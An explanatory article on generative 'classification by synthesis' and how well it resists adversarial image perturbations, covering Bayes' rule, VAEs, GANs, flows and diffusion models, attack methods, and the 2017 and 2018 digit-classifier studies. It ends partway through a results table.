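# Classification by synthesis and its robustness to adversarial inputs

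## Two ways to classify an image, and what an adversarial input is

An image classifier is a program that takes an image, usually stored as a list of pixel values, and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "dog". Most classifiers in use are neural networks that map the pixels directly to a label. Classification by synthesis, also called analysis by synthesis, instead uses a model of what the images of each class look like. It reproduces the input as closely as it can with each model and returns the label of the class whose model comes closest. From 2017 on, several research groups argued that this makes classifiers safer, for two reasons. A system with a model of handwritten digits should give some signal when its input is a letter, and small changes to an image that mislead ordinary networks should affect it less. The first expectation needs a qualification that follows from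 Bayes' rule.

### Bayes' rule and the two routes to a label

Write x for the image and y for the label. A classifier needs p(y|x), the probability of each label given the image. A discriminative classifier learns this quantity directly from labelled examples. A generative classifier learns p(x|y), the probability density of the image x among images of class y, together with p(y), the frequency of the class. Bayes' rule then combines them:

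p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x), where p(x) = Σ p(x|c) p(c), summed over all classes c.

*Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (Ting, 2025) illustrates the two approaches with the task of telling German from Portuguese. One person learns only the sounds that separate the two languages, while another learns to speak both. Learning to speak both is much harder, but it helps when someone starts speaking Finnish. The person who learned only the distinguishing sounds may label Finnish as German or Portuguese with near certainty, while the person who speaks both can tell that it is neither.

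Generative classifiers are older than discriminative ones. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) trace them to Fisher's discriminant analysis of 1936 and attribute their long period out of favor to the lack of good generative models. The best-known example, naive Bayes, assumes that pixels are independent of each other once the class is fixed, which is plainly false of images. Generative classifiers also faced a statistical objection. Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan compared naive Bayes with logistic regression, its discriminative counterpart. According to *Discriminative classification with generative features* (2025), their results suggested that the discriminative method tends to reach a lower error given unlimited data, while the generative method may approach its higher error limit with less data.

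### Certainty about the label is not familiarity with the input

A small example shows what each route knows. Replace the image by a single number x. Class A follows a bell curve centred at −2 and class B a bell curve centred at +2, both with standard deviation 1, and the classes are equally common. The logarithm of the odds for B against A is

log [p(B|x) / p(A|x)] = [(x + 2)² − (x − 2)²] / 2 = 4x.

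Three inputs are enough to see the pattern.

| Input x | Log-odds for B | Probability of B | Density p(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.054 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.9997 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 40 | 1 − 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

At x = 2, the centre of class B, the label is nearly certain and the input is ordinary. At x = 0 both labels are equally likely, but the input is not especially strange, with a density about a quarter of that at x = 2. At x = 10 the label is more certain than anywhere else in the table, although inputs like this practically never occur under either class. The density there is about 80 trillion times lower than at x = 2. The posterior p(y|x) measures only how much better one class explains the input than the other, not how well either explains it.

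The same example shows that a generative model can have this problem too. Ting shows that when two classes are Gaussian with the same covariance matrix Σ and means μ₀ and μ₁, the log-odds are a linear function w·x + b of the input, with w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀). Logistic regression assumes the same form. In the example w = 4 and b = 0, so a logistic regression with enough data would learn the same posterior, including its misplaced certainty at x = 10. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed the same weakness in neural networks built from ReLU units, a very common piecewise linear component. These networks almost always give high-confidence predictions far from their training data.

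The reason is that dividing by p(x) cancels any factor, however small, that p(x|A) and p(x|B) share. A generative classifier computes both densities, and their low values show that x = 10 is very unusual, but normalising over the classes removes that information from the output. To use it, the classifier needs a separate rule for rejecting inputs.

Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, give a simple rule that rejects x if −log p(x) > δ. They set the threshold δ to the mean of −log p(x) over the training data plus α standard deviations. In the example, the mean is about 2.05 and the standard deviation about 0.58, so α = 3 gives δ ≈ 3.8. The rule then rejects inputs beyond roughly ±4.1, including x = 10, where −log p(x) ≈ 33.6, but accepts the ambiguous input x = 0. It also rejects about 2% of genuine inputs, and its usefulness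 depends on how well the model's density matches the real one.

### Four kinds of generative model

Images need a far more flexible model than the bell curve. A neural network can easily assign a positive score to every image, but turning those scores into a probability density requires dividing them by their integral over all possible images. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a monograph, treats this intractable integral as the central problem that led to the different families of deep generative model. Four of these families matter here. For classification, they differ most importantly in whether they give a likelihood, a value of p(x) or p(x|y) for a given image, which is a separate ability from drawing good new images.

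A variational autoencoder (VAE) generates an image from a latent vector z, a short list of numbers drawn from a standard Gaussian. A network called the decoder turns z into an image, and the model adds Gaussian noise around the result. The likelihood p(x) is then an integral over every z that might have produced x, which nobody can compute exactly for a deep decoder. A second network, the encoder, therefore proposes a distribution q(z|x) over plausible latent vectors, and training maximises the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

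ELBO = E_q[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The left-hand term rewards accurate reconstruction; with Gaussian noise it is, up to constants, minus the squared error between the input and the decoder's output. The right-hand term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, and it penalises latent vectors that would be unusual under the Gaussian prior. Tewari (2025), in *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?*, derives the exact relation

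log p(x) = ELBO + KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x)).

A Kullback–Leibler divergence is never negative, so the ELBO never exceeds log p(x), and the two are equal only when the encoder's proposal equals the true distribution of z given x. The gap can differ between classes, so comparing ELBOs can rank the classes differently from comparing likelihoods. Suppose log p(x|A) = −100 and log p(x|B) = −103, so A is the better explanation. If the ELBO is 5 too low for class A and 1 too low for class B, the bounds are −105 and −104, and a classifier that compares them picks B.

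A generative adversarial network (GAN) also maps random numbers to an image, but it is trained without likelihoods. A generator produces images, and a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. The generator learns to produce images that the discriminator mistakes for real. Neither network supplies p(x), and more computation would not solve this. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review, points out that a GAN's possible outputs typically fill only a lower-dimensional surface in the space of images, so almost no real training image lies on it. A classifier built on GANs therefore needs a substitute for the likelihood, such as the distance from the input to the nearest image that the generator can produce.

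A normalising flow gives the likelihood exactly. It transforms a Gaussian vector z into an image x = f(z) through a function f that one can run backwards, and the change-of-variables formula then yields

p(x) = p_z(f⁻¹(x)) · |det Df⁻¹(x)|.

The determinant corrects for stretching. If f doubles a number, it spreads the same probability over twice the length, so the density halves. A flow allows less freedom of design, because every layer must be invertible and have a determinant that is easy to compute, and the latent vector must have as many entries as the image has pixel values.

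A diffusion model is trained on images mixed with Gaussian noise ε. At noise level t, the noisy image is x_t = √ᾱ_t · x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε, where ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t grows. A network learns to predict ε from x_t, and generation reverses the process, turning pure noise into a clean image in many small steps. A single pass through the network does not give an exact likelihood. Li, Kumar and Pathak explain that diffusion models usually train on a reweighted version of a lower bound on log p(x|y), and that the average squared error in predicting the noise can stand in for the likelihood. Later diffusion classifiers use this error to assign labels.

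Only the flow model normally gives an exact likelihood. The VAE gives a lower bound, the diffusion model gives an estimate based on a bound, and the GAN gives no likelihood.

### Adversarial perturbations and their size

An adversarial perturbation is a small change r to an input x that makes a classifier give a wrong label. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) states the usual condition that the changed input x′ = x + r must satisfy d(x′, x) < ε, for some measure of distance d, and receive a different predicted label from x. In the best-known case, a network correctly labelled a photograph as a panda, then labelled it as a gibbon with high confidence after a change too faint to see. The condition assumes that the true label stays the same, because a classifier is right to change its answer if ε is large enough for the change to turn a handwritten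 3 into an 8.

Three measures of size dominate the literature:

- L0 counts the pixels that changed.
- L2 is the Euclidean length of r, the square root of the sum of squared changes.
- L-infinity is the largest change to any single pixel.

The L-infinity, L2 and L0 measures can give very different sizes for the same change. In an image of 784 pixels with values from 0 to 1, shifting every pixel by 0.1 has L-infinity size 0.1, L2 size 2.8 and L0 size 784. Turning one black pixel white has size 1 under all three. A classifier can withstand one of these changes and fail on the other, so a claim of robustness means little without the measure and the limit ε on the size of the change.

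The experiments repeatedly use three datasets, which differ greatly in difficulty. MNIST has 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, at 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images, at 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes that include airplanes, frogs and trucks. ImageNet, in its usual form, has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, some as similar as Siberian huskies and Alaskan malamutes.

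### How attacks find a perturbation

Most attacks run training in reverse. Training changes the network's weights to lower its loss, a number that grows as the prediction moves away from the correct label; an attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss. The fast gradient sign method does this in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y)).

Every pixel value changes by ε in whichever direction increases the loss L. A linear classifier shows why this can be effective even when each change is small. With 784 pixels and weights of typical magnitude 0.1, changing each pixel by 0.1 against the correct class shifts the log-odds by 784 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 7.84. This turns odds of 99 to 1 in favour of the correct label into about 26 to 1 against it. Projected gradient descent, a stronger method, takes many smaller steps and after each one brings the image back within the permitted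 distance of the original.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and parameters, and so can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, but recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier, according to the taxonomy of attacks by NIST (2025), the US standards institute. An attacker can also build a substitute model, create adversarial inputs for it, and use them against the original model, because inputs made for one network often cause errors in another.

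An adaptive attack takes the defence into account. Against a generative classifier with a rejection rule, an ordinary attack tries only to change the label, and may produce an image with p(x) so low that the classifier rejects it. An adaptive attack searches for an image that gets the wrong label and also keeps −log p(x) below δ, so that it is not rejected. A detector that catches every ordinary attack may therefore catch few adaptive ones.

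Gradient masking is the most common reason a weak defence looks strong. The adversarial inputs still exist, but an attacker cannot find them by following the gradient, because it vanishes, some step of the computation has no derivative, or random sampling makes it too noisy. Wiyatno and colleagues describe a case that Florian Tramèr and co-authors found in networks trained against single-step attacks. Very close to the image, the gradient pointed the wrong way, while a larger step in another direction would have raised the loss. Adding a small random step before computing the gradient made the attack succeed more often. When a random step helps like this, the original gradient was probably misleading. Gradient masking is a particular concern with classifiers by synthesis, because many of them draw random samples or search for the best latent vector each time they label an image.

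The standard defence for discriminative classifiers is adversarial training. During training one repeatedly generates adversarial inputs against the current network and adds them with their correct labels. In its strongest common form this means choosing weights θ to minimise the average of the worst loss within the permitted size:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖r‖ ≤ ε of L(x + r, y; θ) ].

Adversarial training is unrelated to generative adversarial networks (GANs), despite the similar name. It usually lowers clean accuracy, the share of unmodified test images that the classifier labels correctly, and it protects the network mainly against the kind of perturbation used in training. Generative classifiers were attractive partly because they might be robust without adversarial training.

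### What an attack can establish, and what a proof can

Robust accuracy at size ε is, ideally, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly under every perturbation within ε. Nobody can try every perturbation. An attack that succeeds on an image proves that an adversarial input exists within the limit, but an attack can also fail because it is too weak to find one that exists. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and it can only fall as attacks improve.

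Some methods can prove that an image's predicted label cannot change under any perturbation smaller than a certain size, called the certified radius. The share of images with a correct label and a certified radius of at least ε is a lower bound on robust accuracy, because an image without a certificate may still be safe. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 test images are already mislabelled or become mislabelled under the strongest known attack, and 350 are correctly labelled with a certified radius of at least ε. True robust accuracy is then between 35% and 60%.

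The upper bound has often turned out to be very loose. NIST describes a history of published defences that worked against relatively weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones. Defensive distillation, for a time the leading defence, lasted less than a year. Several defences accepted at a major machine learning conference in 2018 were broken shortly after acceptance because they relied on gradient masking. Proofs avoid this failure but reduce accuracy or require more computation. Most generative classifiers have only the upper bound, so how reliable a reported figure is depends largely on how hard someone tried to break the classifier.

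## 2017: one generator per class and the claim of safer classification

The idea of recognising an image by working out what could have produced it is much older than deep learning. Theories of perception in the tradition of the nineteenth-century physicist Hermann von Helmholtz treat seeing as inferring the causes of an image. In 2006 Yuille and Kersten, in *Vision as Bayesian inference*, described how a visual system might do this fast enough to be useful. Simple cues such as edges suggest candidate objects, and the system then checks how well a generative model of each candidate accounts for the image. The edges of a printed F also suggest an E or a set of parallel bars, but F accounts for almost all the features, so the system chooses it. In one photograph, the cues suggested a face in the bark of a tree, but comparison with a generative model of faces ruled it out.

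### Digit models before 2017

Programs that recognise handwritten digits this way date from the early 1990s. Hinton, Williams and Revow (1991), in *Adaptive Elastic Models for Hand-Printed Character Recognition*, gave each digit a flexible curve with about eight control points, and chose the digit whose curve was most likely to have produced the image. Revow, Williams and Hinton (1996), in *Using generative models for handwritten digit recognition*, bent each curve to minimise

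E_tot = E_fit + E_def.

E_fit is low when the ink in the image lies close to the curve. E_def grows as the control points move away from their usual positions, so a 4 can be bent into a 9, but only with a high E_def. A small linear network combined these two terms with five other measures to give the label. The system mislabelled 1.50% of a test set of cleanly separated digits, but it processed only about 5.5 images a minute, roughly a hundred times slower than practical recognisers of the time. Revow and colleagues had already complained that statistical recognisers occasionally give confident labels to images that look nothing like a character. The same complaint motivated the 2017 work. Training on junk images helps, but rare kinds of junk are hard to collect.

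The prevailing view in machine learning still favoured discriminative methods. Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, worked out how much less data naive Bayes might need to approach its higher error limit. With n input features, logistic regression needs on the order of n examples to approach its best error, while naive Bayes may need only on the order of log n. The reason is that naive Bayes estimates how often each feature occurs in each class separately, by counting. With two classes and yes-or-no features there are 2n such frequencies. Given m examples of each class, the chance that one estimate is off by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2ε²m), so the chance that any of them is off by that much is at most 4n·exp(−2ε²m). Keeping this below δ requires

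m ≥ log(4n/δ) / (2ε²).

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this gives about 550 examples per class for 784 features and about 670 for 7,840. Accurate frequencies do not guarantee accurate labels, so Ng and Jordan need a further condition. It holds, roughly, when a fixed share of the features carries information about the class and the features do not depend too strongly on one another. Their argument is about data and error rates and does not address strange or hostile inputs.

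In 2006, a generative model briefly took the lead in digit classification among methods that used no knowledge of how pixels are arranged. Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006), in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, trained a single network on images and labels together. To classify an image, they switched on each of ten label units in turn and chose the label that made the most probable combination with the image. The network had an error rate of 1.25% on MNIST, against 1.4% for the best support vector machine and 1.51% for the best ordinary neural network. Convolutional networks, which do use the arrangement of pixels, had already reached 0.95%, and 0.4% with extra distorted training images. Hinton and colleagues expected faster computers to shrink the set of problems on which discriminative methods win, but over the next decade discriminative networks overtook deep belief nets.

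### Searching for the closest image

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Safer Classification by Synthesis*, returned to one model per class, now with GANs and VAEs in place of hand-designed curves. They trained a separate generator G_k on the images of each class k. To label a new image x, the method searches each generator for the latent vector whose image is most similar to x:

z_k* = arg max over z of s(x, G_k(z)).

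It then returns the class k with the highest similarity s(x, G_k(z_k*)). The experiments used the negative Euclidean distance between the two images as s, so the label is the class whose generator produced the closest match to x.

The search is the difficult step because the distance has many local minima as z varies. Wang and colleagues drew random latent vectors, generated an image from each, and kept the vector whose image was closest to x. They then ran L-BFGS from that vector. L-BFGS is a standard optimiser that follows the gradient and estimates curvature from its recent steps. With a VAE, the search can start from the encoder's output instead, and they found that this gave better accuracy than random sampling.

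The GAN version, with 15 numbers in each latent vector, labelled 97.81% of the 10,000 MNIST test images correctly (219 errors). The VAE version, with 10 numbers in each latent vector, used the encoder's output without further search and reached 98.35% (165 errors). The baseline, a nearest-neighbour classifier that copies the label of the most similar training image, scored 96.91% (309 errors). The deep belief net of 2006 had made 125 errors.

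The method resembles nearest-neighbour classification, which searches a finite set of stored images, but the generators can also generate images that lie between the stored ones. Wang and colleagues show digits for which no training image of the right class was close enough but the VAE generated a good match. Both methods provide the matching image and its distance from the input as a visible reason for each label. Unlike nearest-neighbour search, searching the generators does not slow down as the training set grows.

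### Risk and coverage

An accuracy of 98% was no reason to switch from an ordinary network. The case for the method depended on what happens when a classifier may decline to answer, a setting with the name selective classification. A selective classifier gives each label a confidence score and abstains when the score falls below a threshold θ. Two quantities describe the result:

- Coverage is the share of test images with confidence above θ.
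- Risk is the error rate among those images.

If a threshold accepts 800 of 1,000 images and 8 of their labels are wrong, coverage is 80% and risk is 1%. A stricter threshold might accept 500 images with no errors, giving 50% coverage and zero risk. Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold gives a risk-coverage curve. If the confidence score is informative, risk should fall to zero as coverage shrinks. Wang and colleagues preferred this curve to the usual novelty-detection metrics, which measure how well a score separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones but not whether the familiar inputs get the right labels.

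Their comparison network was an ordinary convolutional network, and its confidence score was the largest probability it gave to any label. Earlier work had found this score better for selective classification than more elaborate ones. The score worked well when the network was tested on MNIST alone. At one threshold, the network covered about 90% of the digits without error, and the risk rose sharply only beyond 99% coverage.

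### Letters shown to a digit classifier

The main experiment added 31,460 characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwriting in 50 alphabets, to the MNIST test digits. Wang and colleagues rescaled the characters to 28 by 28 pixels and removed some that a person would read as digits. Since a digit classifier has no correct label for a letter, they counted every label given to a letter as an error. Digits made up 24% of the mixture, so a perfect classifier would have zero risk up to 24% coverage. At any higher coverage c, its risk would be 1 − 0.24/c, or 52% at 50% coverage and 76% at full coverage.

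The ordinary network's risk never reached zero. At the strictest possible threshold, a confidence of 1 to the limit of the computer's precision, it still accepted 5,644 images, of which 343 were Omniglot characters, a risk of 6.1%. It accepted only about 1% of the Omniglot characters at this threshold, but it also rejected almost half of the genuine digits.

Part of this result may come from rounding. In 32-bit arithmetic, a probability becomes exactly 1 once the alternatives fall below a few parts in a hundred million, so thousands of images tie at 1. The network's raw outputs, before conversion to probabilities, could break these ties, but they would not necessarily rank letters below digits, as the point x = 10 showed in the earlier example with two bell curves.

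The generative classifiers used the distance to the closest generated image as their confidence score, with smaller distances meaning more confidence. For one character that the ordinary network had labelled with full confidence, this distance was on the order of 10⁻², compared with 10⁻³ for typical digits. The generative classifiers' risk did fall to zero as coverage shrank. At high coverage, the ordinary network had the lower risk because it made fewer mistakes on genuine digits.

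A risk that vanishes at low coverage is a fairly modest property. It means that the inputs with the very best matches were all correctly labelled digits, but it doesn't establish that the classifier rejected every letter while accepting most digits. The test also used only one pair of datasets, both of pen strokes on a plain background. Still, the ordinary network's risk did not vanish even at low coverage.

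Wang and colleagues also tried a hybrid that used the generators to accept or reject each image and the ordinary network to label the accepted ones. Its risk was no higher than the ordinary network's at any coverage, so it kept the network's accuracy on digits and could also reject letters. This seems the better design for unfamiliar inputs, but it offers much less protection against adversarial perturbations, because a digit with a small change may still lie close to some generated digit, pass the check, and reach a network that the change was designed to fool. Defense-GAN, a 2018 defence, gave the network the generated image instead of the input.

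### When the wrong generator draws the right digit

Rejecting low-confidence images helps with only one of the two kinds of error on MNIST. In an example of that kind, neither the GAN nor the VAE could reproduce an unusually written 6. Both mislabeled it, but the match was poor, and the confidence score was in the lowest 5.48% for the GAN and the lowest 7.07% for the VAE. A moderate threshold would have rejected this image.

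The other case was a 5. The GAN's generator for 8 and the VAE's generator for 6 could each produce a close match to it. When a generator for the wrong class matches the input well, the classifier makes a confident error instead of abstaining. Wang and colleagues saw similar results with newer GANs known for producing better images.

Mayraz and Hinton (2002) had already met this problem in *Recognizing Handwritten Digits Using Hierarchical Products of Experts*. They trained a separate network on each digit and found that the largest model of 7s could reproduce 9s almost perfectly. The more features a model has, and the more local they are, the better it reproduces nearly any image. Their classifier could tolerate this because it compared scores that represent log-probabilities, up to an unknown constant, and did not rely on reconstruction alone. The larger models classified better than the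 smaller ones.

The 2017 method has no such protection. A true likelihood p(x|y) averages over all latent vectors, so it depends on how often a generator draws images near x. The closest-image rule considers only the best vector. Suppose that one in a hundred latent vectors for class 5 gives an image at distance 2.1 from the input, that one in a million for class 8 gives an image at distance 2.0, and that all others give images much farther away. The closest-image rule picks 8. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 around each generated image, the likelihood is about 8,000 times higher for class 5. The 2017 rule has no equivalent of E_def, which dealt with part of this problem for the curves of the 1990s by penalizing unusual shapes.

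Wang and colleagues considered two remedies. The first was to use a GAN whose training can favour image quality over variety, which might stop each generator from drawing other digits. Favouring quality too strongly, though, should produce more errors like the one on the unusual 6. The second was to replace Euclidean distance with a similarity score from a neural network. They recognised that the search could then find generated images that score high but look nothing like the input. Such a search would in effect be an adversarial attack on the classifier's own similarity score.

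### The arguments for safety

*Safer Classification by Synthesis* tested its classifiers on out-of-distribution inputs but not on adversarial perturbations, which it discusses only as background. Wang and colleagues presented the work as a complement to research on perturbations and claimed resilience only to unfamiliar images. The wider claim, that classification by synthesis also resists small hostile changes, depends on three further arguments. These can fail independently, and later experiments tested them separately.

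One argument is that the model must account for the whole image. A discriminative network may use any detail that predicts the label and ignore everything else, so an attacker only has to change that detail. Revow and colleagues had criticised some earlier shape-matching programs for a similar fault, because they could count a match as good while leaving large parts of the image unexplained. Their own model had the reverse problem. It explained all the ink but barely penalised parts of the curve that lay on blank paper, so the model of a 4 could fit an image of a 7 with the 4's crossbar over empty space, and they had to add a separate penalty for this. Euclidean distance penalises both faults because it compares every pixel, but it gives every pixel equal weight, whether or not it matters to the object's identity. This does little harm with a digit on a blank background, but in a photograph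 most of the distance may come from scenery. In 2017, Wang and colleagues knew of no generative model that could reliably capture images as complex as those in ImageNet.

The Omniglot experiment relates directly to another argument, that the classifier can reject unfamiliar inputs. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model trained only on road signs, which would never generate an elephant, so an elephant should match nothing. This argument assumes that unfamiliar inputs always score badly. The model of 7s that reproduced 9s is a small counterexample, and density models trained on photographs later gave some unfamiliar images higher likelihoods than familiar ones. An adaptive attack can also target the rejection rule, which the Omniglot experiment did not test because its characters were not chosen to fool the generators.

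The remaining argument is that the scores change gradually with the input. If an image moves a short distance, its distance to any generated image changes by at most that amount. Work on MNIST in 2018 used this fact to derive a bound on the size of a successful attack. The argument applies to Euclidean distance, so it gives less protection against a change that is tiny at every pixel but large in total. It also assumes that the search always finds the closest generated image. A search that gets stuck in a local minimum can return very different distances for two nearly identical inputs. The most accurate 2017 version is the most vulnerable to this kind of failure because it replaced the search with the VAE's encoder, an ordinary neural network that a small perturbation might mislead.

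## 2018: analysis by synthesis on handwritten digits

The most accurate classifier in *Safer Classification by Synthesis* depended on an encoder that an attacker might fool, and none of the paper's versions penalised unusual latent vectors. In *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) addressed both problems with a classifier they called ABS, for analysis by synthesis, and tested it against many attacks. ABS labelled 99.0% of clean digits correctly and withstood two of three kinds of perturbation far better than the leading defence of the time. Later experiments with human observers made this result harder to interpret.

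### How ABS labels a digit

ABS consists of ten VAEs, one per digit, and each learns only from images of its own digit. The latent vectors have eight numbers. Schott and colleagues use the encoders only during training, so an attacker has no encoder to fool. To label an image x, the classifier repeats a search for each digit c:

1. It tries 8,000 random latent vectors and generates an image from each.
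2. It keeps the vector with the best score.
3. It improves that vector with 50 steps of gradient descent and records the final score, ℓ*_c(x).

The score is a modified ELBO. An ordinary ELBO averages the reconstruction error over a small cloud of latent vectors. ABS fixes the width of the cloud and measures the error only at its centre z, which avoids random sampling:

ℓ*_c(x) = max over z of [ −‖x − G_c(z)‖² / (2σ²) − KL(z) ] + C.

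Here G_c(z) is the image that the decoder for digit c produces, σ is the standard deviation of the noise around it, and KL(z) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the cloud and the Gaussian prior. The result may now exceed the log-likelihood, because the best latent vector usually reconstructs the image better than its neighbours do.

With a fixed width, KL(z) equals ‖z‖²/2 plus a constant. ABS is therefore the closest-image rule of 2017 with an added penalty on latent vectors far from the origin, much like the E_def term that penalised bent curves in the 1990s. A vector of eight numbers drawn from a standard Gaussian has an average squared length of 8, which gives a penalty of 4. A vector with squared length 30 has a penalty of 15, so it scores better than one with squared length 8 only if it lowers the squared distance to the input by more than 22σ².

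This only partly fixes the problem with the closest-image rule. The penalty depends on how far z lies from the origin, but not on how many latent vectors give a good match, so a match from one tiny region of ordinary latent vectors can still determine the label.

Schott and colleagues also tested a variant, Binary ABS, which uses the same VAEs but first rounds every pixel to 0 or 1, with a threshold of 0.5. Most MNIST pixels are already close to black or white, so rounding does little harm to clean images. Binary ABS also multiplies each digit's score by a constant between 0.96 and 1.06, fitted to improve accuracy.

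### Lower confidence for unfamiliar inputs

Normalising over the classes discards the information that an input is unlikely under all of them, as the earlier example with two bell curves showed. ABS keeps some of this information by adding a small constant η to every class:

p(y|x) = (exp(α ℓ*_y(x)) + η) / Σ_c (exp(α ℓ*_c(x)) + η).

The factor α sets how sharply the probabilities respond to the scores. Schott and colleagues chose η so that the median confidence on clean test digits was 0.9. With ten classes and one clear winner, the winner's exponential term is then about 80 times η. Confidence falls to 18% if that term shrinks to the size of η, and to about 10%, the same as a random guess, if it shrinks to a hundredth of η. Without η, confidence would stay near 100% in all three cases as long as the other nine terms were much smaller than the winner's.

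Because η adds the same constant to every class's score, it doesn't change which label the classifier chooses. It therefore doesn't protect against a perturbation that makes the classifier label a 3 as an 8. Its purpose is to stop the classifier from giving confident labels to images that don't resemble any digit.

To test this, Schott and colleagues started from random noise and changed the image to raise the probability of a chosen digit to 90%. An ordinary convolutional network and an adversarially trained one both gave high-confidence labels to the resulting unrecognisable images. ABS gave no confident labels to images far from the training data. Adding η to an ordinary network did not help, because the constant works only when the scores fall on strange inputs, and an ordinary network's scores don't necessarily fall.

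### A bound on the size of a successful attack

Squared distances change gradually as an image changes, so we can calculate a perturbation size too small to change the label. Let r be the distance from an image x to its reconstruction by its own class, and let d be the distance from x to the nearest image that any other class can generate. Suppose for now that the KL terms are equal, so the classifier picks the class with the smaller distance.

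A perturbation of L2 size ε moves the image by ε. The reconstruction by its own class is then at most r + ε away, and every image from another class is still at least d − ε away. The label cannot change while r + ε < d − ε, or

ε < (d − r)/2.

With r = 2 and d = 5, no perturbation smaller than 1.5 can change the label. At exactly 1.5, both distances could equal 3.5.

The full version includes the KL terms. Let K_y be the term for the latent vector that the search found for the correct class on the clean image, and K_0 the smallest possible value, which occurs at z = 0. After the perturbation, the correct class still scores at least

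−K_y − (r + ε)²/(2σ²) + C,

because the old latent vector remains available. Another class scores at most

−K_0 − (d − ε)²/(2σ²) + C,

provided that ε does not exceed d. The correct class wins if (d − ε)² − (r + ε)² > 2σ²(K_y − K_0). The left-hand side factorises into (d + r)(d − r − 2ε), so the condition becomes

ε < (d − r)/2 − σ²(K_y − K_0)/(d + r).

The difference K_y − K_0 is half the squared length of the latent vector. For a typical squared length of 8 and an illustrative σ² of 0.1, the correction is 0.4/7, or about 0.06, which lowers the bound in the example from 1.5 to 1.44. The paper's closed formula adds a distance to a log-likelihood, so it cannot be right as written. The expression here comes from solving the paper's two inequalities.

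The bound is conservative in one respect, because it allows for a perturbation that moves the input directly away from the correct reconstruction and directly towards another class's image at the same time. These two directions rarely coincide.

The bound is optimistic in another respect, because it assumes that the search finds the global optimum. If the search returns d = 5 but another class can generate an image at distance 4, the safe size is 1, not 1.5. The search on the perturbed image must also find a latent vector at least as good as the old one. Schott and colleagues argue that a serious miss is unlikely because the space is smooth, has only eight dimensions, and is searched from the best of 8,000 points. Their argument is reasonable, but the bound is still proved only for an ideal version of ABS, which the program that labels the images approximates.

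They report a mean bound of 0.690 for ABS and 0.601 for Binary ABS over the MNIST test set. They compare these with a mean of 0.48 that Hein and Andriushchenko obtained in 2017 with a different method. Repeating the search with ten random seeds changed the averages by only about 0.005, so the search is consistent, although all ten runs could have missed the same optimum. The averages are also valid only if the calculation used a consistent formula.

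### Attacking a classifier that searches

The bound says nothing about perturbations larger than it covers, so most of the evidence for ABS comes from attacks. The usual attacks need a gradient, and Schott and colleagues could not compute one by the standard method because each label is the outcome of a search. They acknowledged that this might give ABS an unfair advantage and used several kinds of attack to compensate:

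- Gradient attacks with numerical estimates change one pixel at a time and record how the scores respond.
- Transfer attacks compute a perturbation on a substitute network and then find the smallest multiple of it that fools ABS.
- Decision-based attacks use only the predicted label. The Boundary Attack starts from a misclassified image and moves it closer to the original while keeping the wrong label. The new Pointwise Attack adds black and white specks until the label changes, then restores as many pixels as it can.
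- The Latent Descent attack, designed for ABS, finds the best reconstruction by a wrong class and moves the image 1% of the way towards it, repeating until the label changes. It then reduces the perturbation as far as possible.

They kept the smallest successful perturbation for each image, whichever attack found it.

Numerical gradients take a lot of computation here. Labeling one image takes about 80,500 passes through the decoders (10 × 8,050). Estimating one gradient over 784 pixels takes at least 784 labels, or about 63 million passes if every label uses the full search.

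When the search has found a unique best latent vector, the exact gradient of the score can be computed by differentiating the reconstruction error with that vector held fixed. This follows from the envelope theorem, a standard result about maxima. The direction that most quickly raises the score of class c relative to the correct class y is therefore G_c(z_c) − G_y(z_y), the difference between the two reconstructions. The paper does not use this method. Its Latent Descent attack moves towards the wrong reconstruction but not away from the correct one. An attack along the difference between the reconstructions would have been a stronger test and needed less computation, although the paper's numerical estimates approximate the same gradient.

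Latent Descent, the attack designed for ABS, was not the strongest attack against it. At L2 size 1.5 it left 85% accuracy, while the Boundary Attack and one of the attacks with numerical gradients each left 83%. All the attacks combined left 80%. Against Binary ABS, Latent Descent was nearly useless, leaving 97%, while an attack with numerical gradients left 41%. Three very different attacks gave fairly close results against plain ABS, which is some evidence that its L2 figure is roughly correct.

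### Accuracy under three kinds of perturbation

The main comparison was with an adversarially trained network by Aleksander Madry and co-authors. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) reported that this network was more than 89% accurate on MNIST against the strongest attacks in the paper's tests. Schott and colleagues also tested an ordinary convolutional network, another with rounded pixels, and a nearest-neighbour classifier.

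The table gives accuracy on clean images, accuracy under the strongest attack at each size limit, and the median size of the smallest successful perturbation. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Classifier | Clean | L2, limit 1.5 | L-infinity, limit 0.3 | L0, limit 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 8% (1.1) | 0% (0.08) | 19% (9) |
| Ordinary network, rounded pixels | 98.5% | 3% (0.9) | 64% (0.34) | 38% (11) |
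| Nearest neighbour | 96.9% | 53% (1.5) | 22% (0.19) | 34% (10) |
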